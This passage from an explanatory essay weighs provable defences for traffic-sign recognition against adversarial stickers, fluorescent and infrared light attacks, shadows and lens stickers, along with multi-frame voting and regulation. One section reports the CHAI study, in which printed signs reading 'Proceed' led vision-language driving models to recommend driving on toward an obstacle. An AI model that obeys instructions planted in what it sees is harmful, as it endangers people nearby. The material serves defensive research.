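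Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, do this for real networks. For each image, they calculate a lower limit on the lead of the correct label as a linear function of the pattern:

lead ≥ a · δ + b

An optimisation program then finds the single pattern δ that pushes as many of these limits as possible to zero or below. Because the solution is exact, no allowed pattern can reduce accuracy below the certified share. On 100 handwritten digits, with changes of up to 6/255 per pixel, the method certified 78.7% accuracy for one network, compared with 69.0% when every digit could have its own pattern.

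Zeng and colleagues also prove a theorem that extends the result from a sample to the whole population. It doesn't require a larger sample to account for the huge number of patterns, because the worst pattern for the population is fixed before sampling begins. A certificate that covers all patterns must cover that one, even though nobody has identified it. From 1,000 digits, they conclude with 90% confidence that the network would classify more than 84.73% of all such digits correctly under any single allowed pattern.

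Certified training can also sacrifice less accuracy when it assumes that all images share one pattern. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, Xu and Singh trained a network that classified 63.1% of unaltered photographs correctly. The best earlier certified training methods, which allow a separate pattern for each image, reached at most 52.8%. Certified accuracy against shared patterns, calculated in groups of five photographs, was similar, at 39.9% for Xu and Singh's network and 41.6% for the best earlier method. A network trained on simulated shared attacks classified 94.9% of unaltered photographs correctly, but its certified accuracy was only 1.5%. This low figure shows that attack-based training contributes little to a proof, though it doesn't prove that the network is vulnerable.

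These experiments all test faint changes spread over a whole image and added identically each time. A printed sticker would appear larger, tilted or darker depending on the view. The linear limits would have to be rewritten in terms of the printed colours, which seems feasible for flat signs because simple models of viewing them are also linear. The proof would still need a network whose limits stayed tight when a patch could change from black to white. Xu and Singh also warn that the shared-pattern assumption gives a false sense of security if an attacker can make a separate pattern for each image. Someone with a projector might be able to do that to a road sign.

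### When the road differs from the sample

The main objection to any of these guarantees is that the sampled views may not match those on the road. A confidence limit accounts for random sampling error but not for sampling from the wrong distribution. GTSRB comes from daytime video, so even a million more such images would not show how well a classifier recognizes signs at night.

The guarantee can allow for a mismatch of known size. Suppose 5% of the views on the road come from conditions that the sample left out, such as heavy rain, and the other 95% follow the sampled distribution. Even if no view in the rain could be certified, the lower limit would fall only from 58% to 55%. If half of all views came from missing conditions, it would fall to 29%. The share of missing views has to be estimated from other evidence, such as weather records, because it can't be determined from the sample.

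*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) deals with gradual differences, such as changes in colour. It measures the shift by the Wasserstein distance ε, which is roughly the average distance by which one would have to move the sampled images to turn them into those of the new distribution. For a smoothed classifier, the guarantee is

accuracy after the shift ≥ accuracy before the shift − ψ(ε)

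where ψ is now a function that depends on the smoothing noise. If the defender smooths over random brightness changes with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the road is on average 0.1 lighter or darker than the sample, accuracy can fall by at most about 10 percentage points. In principle, the certified share could take the place of accuracy in this formula.

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) instead bounds the average loss under the worst distribution within a chosen distance of the one that generated the data. Both methods assume only that the distribution of road conditions is within a stated distance of the sampled one, rather than that the two match. Measurements from real roads are still needed to justify that distance.

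An attacker who chooses which signs to alter makes the mismatch worse. An attacker with a copy of the classifier could photograph the signs in a town, run the certification program on each photograph and put stickers only on signs without certificates. The certified share among those signs could be zero even if the average for the town were 95%. The relevant figure against such an attacker is the lowest certified share for any individual sign, and estimating it requires a separate sample of views of each sign.

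## Does the certified set include what an attacker can do to a sign?

An attacker who picks the least protected sign can also pick a method that the threat model leaves out. The patch certificates for road signs cover one small square, but an attacker can put up several stickers or a whole printed poster, or shine a lamp on the sign without touching it.

### The certified sticker in centimetres

Randomized smoothing covers almost no stickers. The certificate in the earlier example allowed changes of up to 1.16 in L2 size. Turning a single pixel from black to white exceeds that limit, because it changes three colour values by 1 each, an L2 size of √3 or about 1.7. The earlier 5-by-5 sticker, which turns black into white, measures about 8.7. A patch of that area that changed every colour value equally could change each by no more than 0.13, which would look like a faint tint.

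Adding enough noise to certify a radius of 8.7 would hide almost all of the sign. Even with 100,000 noisy copies, the radius is at most 3.8 times the standard deviation of the noise, so a radius of 8.7 would need a standard deviation of about 2.3, more than twice the difference between black and white.

Patch certificates allow changes of any strength, so only the size of the sticker matters. Saxena and colleagues certify a patch 5 pixels wide in an image 32 pixels wide. If the image is cropped tightly to a stop sign 76 centimetres wide, the patch is 12 centimetres wide on the sign. If the crop leaves a margin of 10% of the sign's width on each side, the patch is 14 centimetres wide.

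The certificate covers anything an attacker puts inside such a square, including several tiny stickers or a scrawl. It doesn't cover a strip 2 centimetres wide and 40 centimetres long, although the strip has little more than half the square's area.

Most of the patterns that fooled networks outdoors were too large or too spread out to fit in the certified square. Zhao and colleagues' stickers covered 20% to 25% of a stop sign, while a 12-centimetre square covers about 3%. RP2's stickers are several black and white strips, and no small square contains them all. The smallest patch that Hingun and colleagues tested has about three times the area of the certified square on the same sign. A thin ring along the sign's edge covers few pixels, but the smallest square that contains it is as large as the sign.

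No useful certificate can protect against a poster that covers the whole sign. An attacker could print an 80 sign and hang it over a 30 sign, and a classifier that still output "30" would be misclassifying what is visible. A certificate can help only while enough of the original sign remains visible.

The certified set also includes changes that no attacker could make, such as a sticker floating beside the sign or colours that no printer can produce. Excluding them would hardly help double masking, because its masks hide a sticker of any colour and most of its errors come from masks over the centre of the sign, where a real sticker can go.

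### What the camera does to a sticker

The theorem behind double masking assumes that the clean image and the altered one are identical outside the sticker. This is true when a program pastes a patch into an image file, but a camera can spread the effect of a real sticker to other pixels.

Distance alone has little effect on the sticker's share of the image, because the sticker and the sign shrink together as the camera moves away and the software rescales each crop to the same size. The share changes if the detector's box doesn't fit the sign. If the box is 10% narrower than the sign, a sticker that should be 5 pixels wide becomes 5.6 pixels wide after rescaling.

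The pixel grid matters more, because a sticker exactly five pixels wide rarely lines up with it and so usually touches six columns of pixels. A sticker can be at most four pixels wide, or 9.5 centimetres on the stop sign, if it is to touch no more than five columns wherever it is placed. The attacker can also rotate the sticker. A 12-centimetre square turned by 45° is 17 centimetres wide and high, and an upright mask has to cover all of it.

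Oblique views distort the sticker further. When the camera is 5 metres from a stop sign and 60° off to one side, the near edge of the sign looks larger than the far edge, so a sticker at the near edge takes up about 12% more of the sign's width than it would from the front.

The lens, the sensor's colour interpolation and the rescaling of the crop all mix neighbouring pixels. If together they spread a 5-pixel sticker by one pixel on each side, it affects seven pixels. Saxena and colleagues' masks are 9 pixels wide and start every 5 pixels, so one of them always covers a 5-pixel sticker, but a 7-pixel area can fall partly outside every mask.

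The defender can enlarge the masks to 11 pixels, but two of them would then hide up to 24% of the image instead of 16%. Or the defender can keep the 9-pixel masks and start one every 3 pixels, which raises the number of masks from 36 to 81 and the number of predictions needed to certify an image from 666 to 3,321. Either change restores the proof for blur of that width, though probably with fewer certified images.

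Compression can spread the change much farther. JPEG divides a picture into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and stores each as a combination of patterns, so changing one pixel can slightly alter the whole block. If the sign is 32 pixels wide in the camera frame, a 5-pixel sticker can straddle four blocks and affect a 16-by-16 square, a quarter of the cropped image. Masks big enough to cover this square would hide most of the symbol. The problem shrinks as the car approaches, because the blocks become small compared with the sign, and disappears if the car processes uncompressed images.

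Automatic exposure can change every pixel. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) photographed a speed-limit sign with glowing displays of three sizes in front of it. The camera compensated for the extra light of the larger displays, which changed the brightness of the rest of the picture. A paper sticker gives off no light, and a distant sign fills little of the frame, so a sticker's effect on the exposure is probably much smaller. But any effect breaks the assumption that pixels outside the sticker stay the same.

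A larger mask can't account for a sticker's effect on the exposure of the whole image. But a tester can compare the altered sign with a clean photograph taken at the exposure the sticker caused, rather than at the usual one. The two images are then identical outside the sticker, so the theorem applies if that clean photograph has a certificate. The tester would therefore have to certify each sign at a range of exposures. Saxena and colleagues multiplied the brightness of their training images by random factors between 0.7 and 1.3, which may make such certificates easier to obtain but doesn't provide them. They leave tests with physical stickers to future work.

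### Larger stickers, more stickers and other shapes

The proof holds for a square of any size, but a larger square needs larger masks. The table shows how much of a 32-by-32 image two masks can hide when mask positions are 5 pixels apart.

| Patch in the image | Width on a 76 cm sign | Mask width | Most that two masks can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels | 12 cm | 9 pixels | 16% |
| 7 pixels | 17 cm | 11 pixels | 24% |
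| 10 pixels | 24 cm | 14 pixels | 38% |
| 15 pixels | 36 cm | 19 pixels | 67% |

On ImageNet, certified accuracy seems to fall slowly as the patch grows. In the two separate tests described earlier, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy was only four percentage points lower against a 3% patch than against a 2% patch. It will probably fall faster on signs, because the details that distinguish them often occupy a small central area. Saxena and colleagues report results for only one patch size, so the rate of decline on signs is unknown.

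Double masking can also handle two stickers by treating each pair of masks as a single mask that covers two areas. Some pair is sure to hide both stickers, so the same proof applies. Certification then has to check every pair of these pairs, meaning every combination of up to four masks. With 36 masks, that takes 66,711 predictions, compared with 666 for one sticker. The classifier would also have to recognize signs with almost a third of the image hidden.

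The limit that applies to every defence also becomes stricter, because two signs must now remain distinguishable after removing any four patch-sized regions instead of two. A stop sign might meet that condition, but two speed limits that differ in one digit would not.

For other shapes, the defender needs masks that fit them. Vertical and horizontal strips are manageable because long, thin masks can cover them without hiding much else. Diagonal strips would need slanted masks at many angles, and each additional mask has to be combined with all the others. Covering every small shape soon requires an impractical number of predictions, so a realistic certificate has to be limited to specified shapes.

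### Ink that glows under ultraviolet light

Some attacks use light to change a sign only when a target approaches. *ITPATCH* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) marks the sign with fluorescent ink that is transparent under ordinary light and glows under an ultraviolet lamp. The attacker can switch the lamp on for one car and off for the next, which makes the attack harder to discover than a permanent sticker.

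The test took place on a closed road with the lamp 2 metres from the sign. A Tesla Model Y recorded the video, but research networks on a computer did the recognition, so the results don't show how the Tesla would have responded. At 200 lux, roughly the light in a dim room, four classifiers misread the sign in at least 98.9% of frames. At 3,000 lux, which is still darker than most daylight, they misread it in 75% to 84% of frames.

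Hiding the sign from a detector was harder. The attack on YOLO v3 succeeded in 91.6% of frames at 200 lux and 31.5% at 3,000 lux. Making a false stop sign appear on a blank sign still worked in 89.6% of frames at 3,000 lux. Yuan and colleagues conclude that this attack works even in clear daylight, but they report no results above 3,000 lux.

The glowing area looks like an ordinary patch, but it's too large for the certificate. In Yuan and colleagues' distance tests, the ink had a radius of 14 centimetres on a sign 60 centimetres wide, which is about 15 pixels across in a 32-pixel image, as large as the biggest patch in the table. The lamp also brightens the rest of the sign slightly, as they assume in their simulation. Certifying the sign at several brightness levels could account for this brightening, but not for a patch of that size.

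### Infrared light

Many image sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people can't see. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues shine an infrared flashlight at a sign through a film printed with small dark squares. In the camera's image, the lit parts of the sign shift in colour, mostly towards red, while the parts shaded by the squares keep their normal colours. The attacker needs the scores that the target classifier gives to test images, but not its weights.

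The table shows how often the attack produced the intended wrong reading in simulations with German signs, using up to 192 squares.

| Ambient light | Speed limit read as the lowest limit | Speed limit read as the highest limit | Stop sign read as a speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lux | 96.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| 2,000 lux | 92.5% | 99.6% | 69.2% |
| 4,000 lux | 41.1% | 62.7% | 15.1% |
| 5,000 lux | 4.7% | 10.4% | 1.3% |

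Daylight washes out the flashlight's beam, so the attack nearly stops working at 5,000 lux in these simulations. Zimmer and colleagues report success rates of up to 100% in physical tests, including tests in a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h.

No patch certificate covers this attack, because the colour shift affects nearly everything except the squares. Double masking would still not cover it if the infrared tint were treated as a change in lighting and the squares as the stickers, because even the sparsest version in the simulations scatters up to 16 squares across the sign, far more than the method can handle.

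Kühr and colleagues use a spinning blade fitted with infrared lights. If the camera's exposure lasts at least one rotation, the lights blur into a bright disc on the sign, while people see only a nearly transparent fan. With a disc 30 centimetres wide, a ResNet-50 trained on GTSRB misread a stop sign in at least 99.7% of frames at 5 to 20 metres. Results varied widely across the 12 models, and Faster R-CNN still recognized the stop sign at every distance when the display showed a full disc.

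They also drove towards a speed-limit sign with a 15-centimetre display on it in an indoor car park, starting 30 metres away and travelling at no more than 10 km/h. Over five runs, seven classifiers misread between 23% and 98% of the frames. The test included no commercial sign-recognition system. The attack doesn't work in bright daylight because exposures are too short to capture a full rotation.

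The smallest display, 10 centimetres wide, is the most relevant to certificates because it was barely wider than the certified patch, assuming the speed-limit sign had the usual diameter of 60 centimetres. When it showed a full disc, it never fooled the ResNet-50 at 5 metres but fooled it in every frame at 10, 15 and 20 metres. One likely reason is glare, which Kühr and colleagues simulate by enlarging the disc by 20% to 50%. With a 50% enlargement, a 10-centimetre display would look 15 centimetres wide, or 8 pixels in a 32-pixel image. The measured width of an object that gives off light therefore doesn't show whether it belongs to the certified set.

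A filter that blocks infrared light is a simple defence. When Kühr and colleagues put one on the same camera, the display vanished from the picture and both classifiers read every image correctly. Sources disagree on whether cars have such filters. Yuan and colleagues cite reports that most commercial cameras have them, whereas Zimmer and colleagues say that carmakers often leave them out because they add cost and worsen night vision. The two infrared attacks may therefore threaten some car models but not others.

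### Shadows and stickers on the lens

Casting a shadow needs no special equipment, but the attacker has to place an obstacle near the sign, which Yuan and colleagues note may attract attention. In tests by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, simulated shadows made ordinary networks misread many signs. A shadow across half the sign is too large for a patch certificate, and certificates for uniform brightness changes don't cover it either. But it should be easier to certify than a sticker, because it can be described by just the positions of its corners and how dark it is. The methods that bound each pixel over a range of angles could in principle bound it over a range of shadows.

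An attacker with access to the car can alter the camera instead of the sign. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) put a transparent film with small coloured dots over the lens. The dots are so close to the lens that they appear as soft, translucent spots in every picture. In video tests on five pairs of everyday objects, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label in 52% of cases on average, and its accuracy fell to 27%. In a simulation with realistic dots, accuracy on ImageNet's "street sign" class fell from 64% to 18%. That class covers street signs in general, so the result doesn't show how the attack would affect a system that reads speed limits.

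These spots are faint but large. A spot with an opacity of 30% that covers a tenth of a 32-by-32 image can have an L2 size of up to 5.3, well outside the smoothing radius of 1.16, and the attack uses up to ten spots. One disadvantage for the attacker is that the spots stay fixed in the frame while the sign moves across it as the car approaches, so they fall on different parts of the sign or miss it altogether.

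### Signs that give instructions

Some experimental driving systems use vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in words. These models can read any text beside the road and may follow it as an instruction. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested signs with short commands such as "Proceed", choosing the wording and colours that most often changed the model's decision.

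In one scenario, DriveLM, a research driving system, had to choose a car's action while pedestrians were crossing in front of it. With GPT-4o as its model, it gave the attacker's chosen answer in 81.9% of trials on images not used to optimise the attack, compared with 2.1% without a sign. With InternVL2.5, a smaller open model, it gave that answer in 51.3% of trials with the sign and 33.1% without one. It would therefore have given many of those answers without the attack.

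Burbano and colleagues also printed the signs and placed them in view of a small robot car while another robot blocked its path. GPT-4o's output was to drive on in 87.8% of trials when the sign was on the other robot and 92.5% when it was nearby, compared with 4.3% without a sign. One output included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but the recommendation was still to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may respond differently.

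This attack differs from all the others because the model reads the sign correctly. A classifier that can output only traffic-sign types cannot follow a written command, so the attack doesn't apply to most of the systems described so far. Burbano and colleagues suggest that provable patch defences could be adapted to counter the attack, since a mask that covers the sign also hides its text.

If a certificate guaranteed that no object the size of a stop sign could change a car's decision to drive on, the car would have to ignore real stop signs. Such a proof would therefore need to separate signs the car should obey from those it shouldn't, which can't always be done by appearance alone. Burbano and colleagues point out that autonomous cars already struggle with road workers who hold up legitimate signs.

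### What a certificate takes away from the attacker

Researchers who favour certificates can concede all these gaps and still defend the proof. No threat model covers everything, but a certificate rules out the attacks inside its set, including ones nobody has invented yet. That set isn't trivial for signs. Even the weak attack Saxena and colleagues tried made an ordinary ResNet-50 misread nearly a quarter of the signs, and a sticker the width of a compact disc is easy to carry and to overlook.

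If that sticker no longer works, the attacker has to accept some disadvantage. A larger sticker is more conspicuous, a fluorescent one needs a lamp close to the sign, and the infrared attacks need a camera without a filter and fail in bright daylight. Carmakers can defend against some of these attacks separately, for example by fitting the filter, so a certificate is more valuable combined with other protections than alone.

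However, the argument applies only to images that have a certificate. Saxena and colleagues' best network left 40% of its test images without one. An attacker who finds a sign in that group may still succeed with a sticker small enough to be in the certified set.

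## Does a certificate for one image hold for a moving car?

A car may photograph the same sign dozens of times as it approaches, so fooling the classifier on one image isn't enough to fool the car. But the car can also fail in more ways than a classifier can, because it has to find the sign in the whole camera frame, crop it, classify it and combine the results from many frames. The patch certificates for road signs cover only the classification step.

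### Finding the sign

A certificate for a cropped sign assumes that the crop is the same with and without the sticker. In a car, a detector sets the crop, and a sticker can affect the detector too, even from outside the sign. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) cites earlier attacks in which a patch far from an object made a detector miss it.

DetectorGuard runs an ordinary detector, which draws boxes around objects, alongside a second network that checks small windows of the image for any object. If the second network finds an object where the detector has drawn no box, DetectorGuard raises an alert.

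The proof depends on the second network. As in PatchGuard, a patch can corrupt only a few of the network's features, because each depends on a small region of the image, here 33 by 33 pixels. DetectorGuard also sets negative feature scores to zero, which limits how much each corrupted feature can lower a window's score. Suppose ten features each add 2 points to a window's score, the threshold is 11 and a patch can reach four of them. The attacker can remove at most 8 points, which leaves 12, so the window still counts as containing an object. Without the cut-off at zero, a single corrupted feature could contribute −100. If enough neighbouring windows pass this test for every position of the patch, the object has a certificate, which guarantees that either the detector will find at least part of it or DetectorGuard will raise an alert.

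An alert is a weaker result than a correct detection. Xiang and Mittal suggest that a car could respond to an alert by returning control to the driver, but an attacker could then use a sticker to cause alerts. False alerts also occur without an attack. On KITTI, a set of road scenes recorded from a car, DetectorGuard with the detector YOLOv4 raised an alert on 1.7% of clean images. At 30 frames a second, that would average one false alert every two seconds, though they would probably come in clusters.

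*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) avoids alerts by hiding part of the image at a time. The program draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the frame and runs an ordinary detector twice for each line, first with one side blanked out and then with the other. Some of these 120 masked images hide the whole patch, and the detector may still find the object in what remains. The program adds the detections from the masked images to those from the unmasked image and removes duplicates.

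Removing duplicates could give an attacker an opening, because a false box might displace a correct one. ObjectSeeker therefore discards a box found in a masked image only if a box from the unmasked image has the same label and covers more than 60% of it. Suppose the detector finds 70% of a sign in a masked image, with no part of the box outside the sign. Any box that displaces this one must cover more than 0.6 × 70% = 42% of the sign. In general, if b is the box found in the masked image and s is the true outline of the sign, the guaranteed overlap, as a share of the sign's area, is

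(0.6 × area of b − area of b outside s) / area of s

ObjectSeeker certifies the object if this number is above zero for every possible patch position. The main results count any overlap, so a certified box may cover only a small part of the object.

The table shows the share of objects certified against one square patch covering 1% of the frame. Both defences used the YOLOR detector. VOC and COCO are collections of everyday photographs. The detector's settings were chosen so that it found 80% of the VOC objects and 60% of the COCO objects without an attack.

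| Position of the patch | DetectorGuard, VOC | ObjectSeeker, VOC | DetectorGuard, COCO | ObjectSeeker, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 32.7% | 58.9% | 13.7% | 41.5% |
| Close to the object | 25.1% | 46.7% | 8.0% | 28.8% |
| On the object | 12.0% | 18.0% | 3.0% | 15.5% |

ObjectSeeker raises no alerts, whereas DetectorGuard raised false alerts on 5.2% of the VOC images and 2.4% of the COCO images. ObjectSeeker's certified results also require a guaranteed correct label, which DetectorGuard's don't. ObjectSeeker's certified share hardly changed when the square patch was replaced by a strip up to 16 times as long as it was wide, because masking half the image covers a strip as easily as a square. But double masking needs special masks for strips.

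The bottom row is the relevant one for a sticker on a sign. Its figures are low, but they may understate what is possible for signs because the patch is a fixed share of the frame. In a frame of 1,000 by 600 pixels, a 1% patch is 77 pixels wide. If the camera's field of view is 50° wide, a stop sign 20 metres away is only about 41 pixels wide, so the patch could cover it completely, leaving nothing for a detector to find. A real 12-centimetre sticker would be 6 to 7 pixels wide at that distance.

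Neither set of results shows how well the defences protect road signs. VOC contains no signs, the only signs in COCO are stop signs, and Xiang and Mittal sorted the KITTI objects into cars, pedestrians and cyclists. With a slightly smaller patch, covering 0.6% of the frame, DetectorGuard certified 2.1% of the KITTI objects when the patch was on the object. Almost 45% of the KITTI objects were smaller than the patch.

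Signs are likely to be difficult for ObjectSeeker even when the sticker is small. If a 12-centimetre sticker is centred on a stop sign, any half-image mask that covers it leaves at most 42% of the sign's width or height visible. A detector might recognize a stop sign from that much of its red face, but it would have more trouble telling one speed limit from another if the mask hid the first digit.

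### Joining detection to reading

The proofs for a certified detector, which finds the sign, and a certified classifier, which reads it, do not yet combine into one guarantee. The classifier's certificate applies to one particular crop, but ObjectSeeker guarantees only that a box overlaps the sign, and the attacker may be able to influence where the box's edges fall.

A combined proof would have to certify every crop the detector might produce under attack. If each of a crop's four edges could be in any of five positions, there would be 5⁴ = 625 crops. At 666 predictions each, certifying one sign in one frame would take 416,250 predictions.

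Xiang and colleagues also present a version of ObjectSeeker with a stronger guarantee on position, which requires the overlap between the box and the object to be at least half of the total area they cover. With YOLOR, this version certified 48.3% of VOC objects and 37.8% of COCO objects, but only against patches far from the object, so the guarantee doesn't cover a sticker on the sign. Even a box that meets the overlap requirement could cut off half the sign.

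A bigger gap is that neither DetectorGuard nor ObjectSeeker rules out false signs. If the detector reports an object and DetectorGuard's second network finds nothing there, DetectorGuard accepts the detection. This rule keeps accuracy high on clean images, because the second network misses many real objects, but it also lets false signs through. ObjectSeeker guarantees that a certified object will be among its detections, but not that every detection is real. A 30 sign could be certified while ObjectSeeker also reports an 80 sign in the same place.

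Xiang and Mittal propose checking each box with a robust classifier that can label it "background". They describe this as an empirical defence and concede that the classifier may still mislabel a box filled mostly by the patch. They consider this acceptable because a patch has no correct label, but the error matters when it makes a car slow down for a false stop sign.

### From one frame to a whole drive

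Most of the cars that Wang and colleagues tested store a sign once they have detected it. If a future system could certify both the detection and the reading of a sign, and a single correct reading were enough to store it, one certified frame would defeat a hiding attack, even if the car missed the sign in every other frame. This holds only if the car hasn't already stored a wrong reading and a later wrong reading can't replace the correct one.

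A certificate for one frame does not guarantee which speed limit the car displays. A sticker might make the car read a 30 sign as 80 from 40 metres away, and the first certified frame might not come until 15 metres. The certificate guarantees that the car will read "30" in that frame, but the car may keep displaying "80".

A system could instead require several frames to agree before it stores a sign. Let N be the number of frames in which the sign is visible, r the number that must agree, and h the number that have certificates. The correct sign is sure to be stored if h is at least r. The remaining N − h frames can't store a wrong sign if there are fewer than r of them. Both conditions hold if

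h ≥ r and h ≥ N − r + 1

If 18 of 30 frames have certificates, any r from 13 to 18 guarantees the correct sign and excludes every wrong one. With r = 1, all 30 frames would need certificates. Requiring more than half of the frames to agree takes only 16 certificates, the fewest for any r.

This argument holds even if the frames aren't independent, because each certificate covers every permitted sticker, including one that the attacker has optimised for the whole approach. But to ensure a stop, the certified frames must come before the car is within 20 metres of the stop sign, roughly its braking distance at 60 km/h. At that speed, a camera that takes 30 frames a second records 54 frames between 50 and 20 metres from the sign, so a majority would be 28. The frames closer than 20 metres are probably the easiest to certify, since Xiang and Mittal certified a larger share of objects in classes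 that appear larger in the image.

Independence does matter when predicting the result of a drive from the share of images with certificates, because successive frames are so similar. Between two frames, the car moves 56 centimetres, which enlarges a sign 20 metres away by only 3%. If the network can't tell a 30 sign from an 80 sign with the first digit hidden in one frame, it will probably fail in the next as well. Saxena and colleagues certified 60.0% of their cropped signs. Treating the 54 frames as independent, each with a 40% chance of lacking a certificate, would therefore give an implausibly low chance that all of them lack one, about 1 in 3 × 10²¹.

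At the other extreme, all frames of a sign might pass or fail together. A drive would then have a 60% chance of including a certified frame, no matter how many frames the camera took. The true figure lies between 60% and near certainty, and finding it requires counting signs or drives instead of frames. Saxena and colleagues report the share of images certified, but not how many signs had at least one, or a majority, of their images certified.

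Averages are also of little use for judging systems that need an unbroken run of correct readings. If three frames in a row must agree and each has an independent 60% chance of a certificate, all three frames in a given set will be certified 22% of the time. For 30 frames in a row, or one second, the chance is about 1 in 4.5 million. Because the frames are similar, long certified runs would be more common than this, but so would long uncertified runs. The memory experiments by Wang and colleagues don't show how many readings a car needs before it stores a sign.

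### Discarding doubtful frames

A car sees the same sign in many frames, so it can ignore any frame that looks suspicious. A simple test classifies the image first without a mask, then once with each mask. If any result differs, the system raises a warning and skips the frame.

If the classifier reads a clean sign correctly under each mask alone, this test guarantees that no sticker can cause a wrong reading without a warning, because the mask that hides the sticker restores the correct label. With 36 masks, checking a clean image for this guarantee takes 36 predictions instead of 666, because the masks only need to be applied one at a time.

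The guarantee rules out silent errors but doesn't ensure that the car ever reads the sign. A sticker that causes a warning in every frame would work as a hiding attack. Clean signs also cause warnings when one of the masks changes the answer. With the small network that Saxena and colleagues trained normally, a single mask over the centre caused errors on up to 59% of clean signs, so more than half of them would cause warnings. Their mask-aware training should reduce these warnings, but they don't report by how much.

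Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, extend this type of guarantee with a method called HiCert. Earlier methods couldn't certify an image if the network misclassified it or gave different labels to its masked copies, but HiCert can certify some of these images. However, HiCert detects attacks on classifiers and doesn't find objects in a camera frame.

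MRCert, the method by Zhou and colleagues that can certify an image already containing a sticker, would suit a car with memory even better. The car could store only readings certified at the time, which would keep a wrong reading from being stored first. MRCert's certificates assume at most one sticker, but the method can sometimes detect that an image probably contains more. It then returns its best prediction without a certificate.

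### The cost of running a defence

Double masking takes at most 666 predictions for one sign in one frame, or about 20,000 a second at 30 frames a second. A car usually needs far fewer, because the defence can stop after the 36 single-mask predictions if they all agree, as they should for most clean signs after suitable training. Certifying a test image takes all 666 and also requires knowing the correct label.

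The table compares the computation needed for one sign, using the same 36 masks for the three classifier methods. The figures for MRCert assume that it checks each combination of masks only once.

| Method | Network runs per frame | Runs per second |
|---|---|---|
| Warning if any mask changes the answer | 37 crops | about 1,100 |
| Double masking, all predictions agree | 36 crops | about 1,100 |
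| Double masking, maximum | 666 crops | about 20,000 |
| MRCert, certifying a clean image | about 7,800 crops | about 234,000 |
| MRCert, maximum | about 66,700 crops | about 2 million |
| ObjectSeeker | 121 whole frames | about 3,600 |

Running a network on a small crop takes much less computation than running it on a whole frame. The 666 masked copies of a 32-by-32 crop contain about 680,000 pixels, little more than one frame of 1,000 by 600 pixels. For the small network of Saxena and colleagues, 20,000 predictions a second may therefore be feasible. Their ResNet-50 takes crops of 128 by 128 pixels, so its 666 copies contain as many pixels as 18 frames, and it also does more computation per pixel.

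*PatchCURE* saves work by splitting the network in two. The first part processes the image once, and double masking applies only to the second part, which repeats its calculation for each combination of masks. For this to be safe, the first part must not let the sticker spread to all the features. If each feature depends on a region r pixels wide, and neighbouring regions start s pixels apart, a patch p pixels wide can affect at most

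(p + r − 1) / s

features along one direction, rounded up. In one version, each feature depends on a vertical band 16 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide. A 32-pixel patch can then corrupt at most 3 of the 14 bands, since (32 + 16 − 1) / 16 = 2.9.

The position of the split determines the trade-off between speed and certified accuracy. If nearly the whole network belongs to the first part, the repeated second part is a small final layer, and the defence runs about as fast as an undefended network. Many earlier defences needed 10 to 100 times as much computing. The fastest versions of PatchCURE certify over 18 percentage points more ImageNet photographs than earlier fast defences, but fewer than PatchCleanser. If the first part is empty, PatchCURE becomes PatchCleanser, with the same accuracy and computing needs.

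PatchCURE's tests cover everyday photographs and house numbers. On road signs, features computed from only a narrow band of the image could be a disadvantage, as they are for the earlier defences that vote over bands. The saving in computation may also matter less for signs than for photographs, since a small network can classify a small crop.

Detection is harder to speed up. DetectorGuard adds little delay if its two networks run on separate graphics processors. On KITTI, each image took 56.2 milliseconds, against 55.8 for the detector alone, which allows about 18 frames a second. ObjectSeeker reached 25 frames a second on VOC, but only with eight graphics processors and other optimisations. When both were limited to less than 20 times the ordinary detector's computation, DetectorGuard certified more objects than ObjectSeeker.

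Xiang and colleagues suggest running ObjectSeeker on only some of the frames. For a car that remembers signs, this could work well against hiding attacks, because a few certified frames may be enough. Running it on every tenth frame would reduce the work to about 360 detector runs a second. Skipping frames wouldn't help against false signs, which could enter the car's memory through any of the uncertified frames. If the car ignored those frames, it would have only five chances instead of 54 to read a stop sign between 50 and 20 metres away.

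### Maps as a second opinion

A printed sticker can't alter a map, so a map could protect against a misread speed limit without any proof about the camera. How much it helps depends on what the car does when the map and camera disagree. If the car always adopts the lower limit, a sticker that turns 30 into 80 has no effect wherever the map correctly lists 30, but a false 5 km/h sign, like the one in the DiffSign tests, would still slow the car down. If the car always uses the map's limit, the false sign has no effect, but the car also ignores every real sign newer than the map.

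Roadworks are a weak point under both rules. If a temporary sign lowers the limit from 100 km/h to 60 and a sticker hides that sign, the map won't reveal the error, because it still gives the permanent limit of 100. An attacker could choose such places. Stop signs are also vulnerable, since maps omit some of them.

Other sensors help less with signs than with cars or pedestrians. Lidar could show whether there is a flat plate beside the road, which would expose a false sign projected into the air or added to the image digitally. But a printed poster on a board is also a flat plate, and lidar's distance measurements don't reveal what the print means.

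Two cameras don't provide fully independent evidence either. If both cameras use the same network, a sticker trained over many viewpoints may fool both at once. Different networks would make the attack harder, as the uneven results of transfer attacks suggest, but agreement between them wouldn't be a proof.

### What the rules require

European and international rules deal separately with ordinary errors and deliberate attacks. The EU's technical rules for intelligent speed assistance, adopted in 2021, require tests of whether a car shows the correct speed limit for ordinary signs, but they don't require tests with adversarial patterns.

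UN Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity covers attacks. It requires manufacturers to identify and manage the risks to each vehicle type, and to test their security measures before approval. A manufacturer that identified stickers on signs as a serious risk would have to address that risk, but the regulation doesn't prescribe a test for them or require a mathematical proof.

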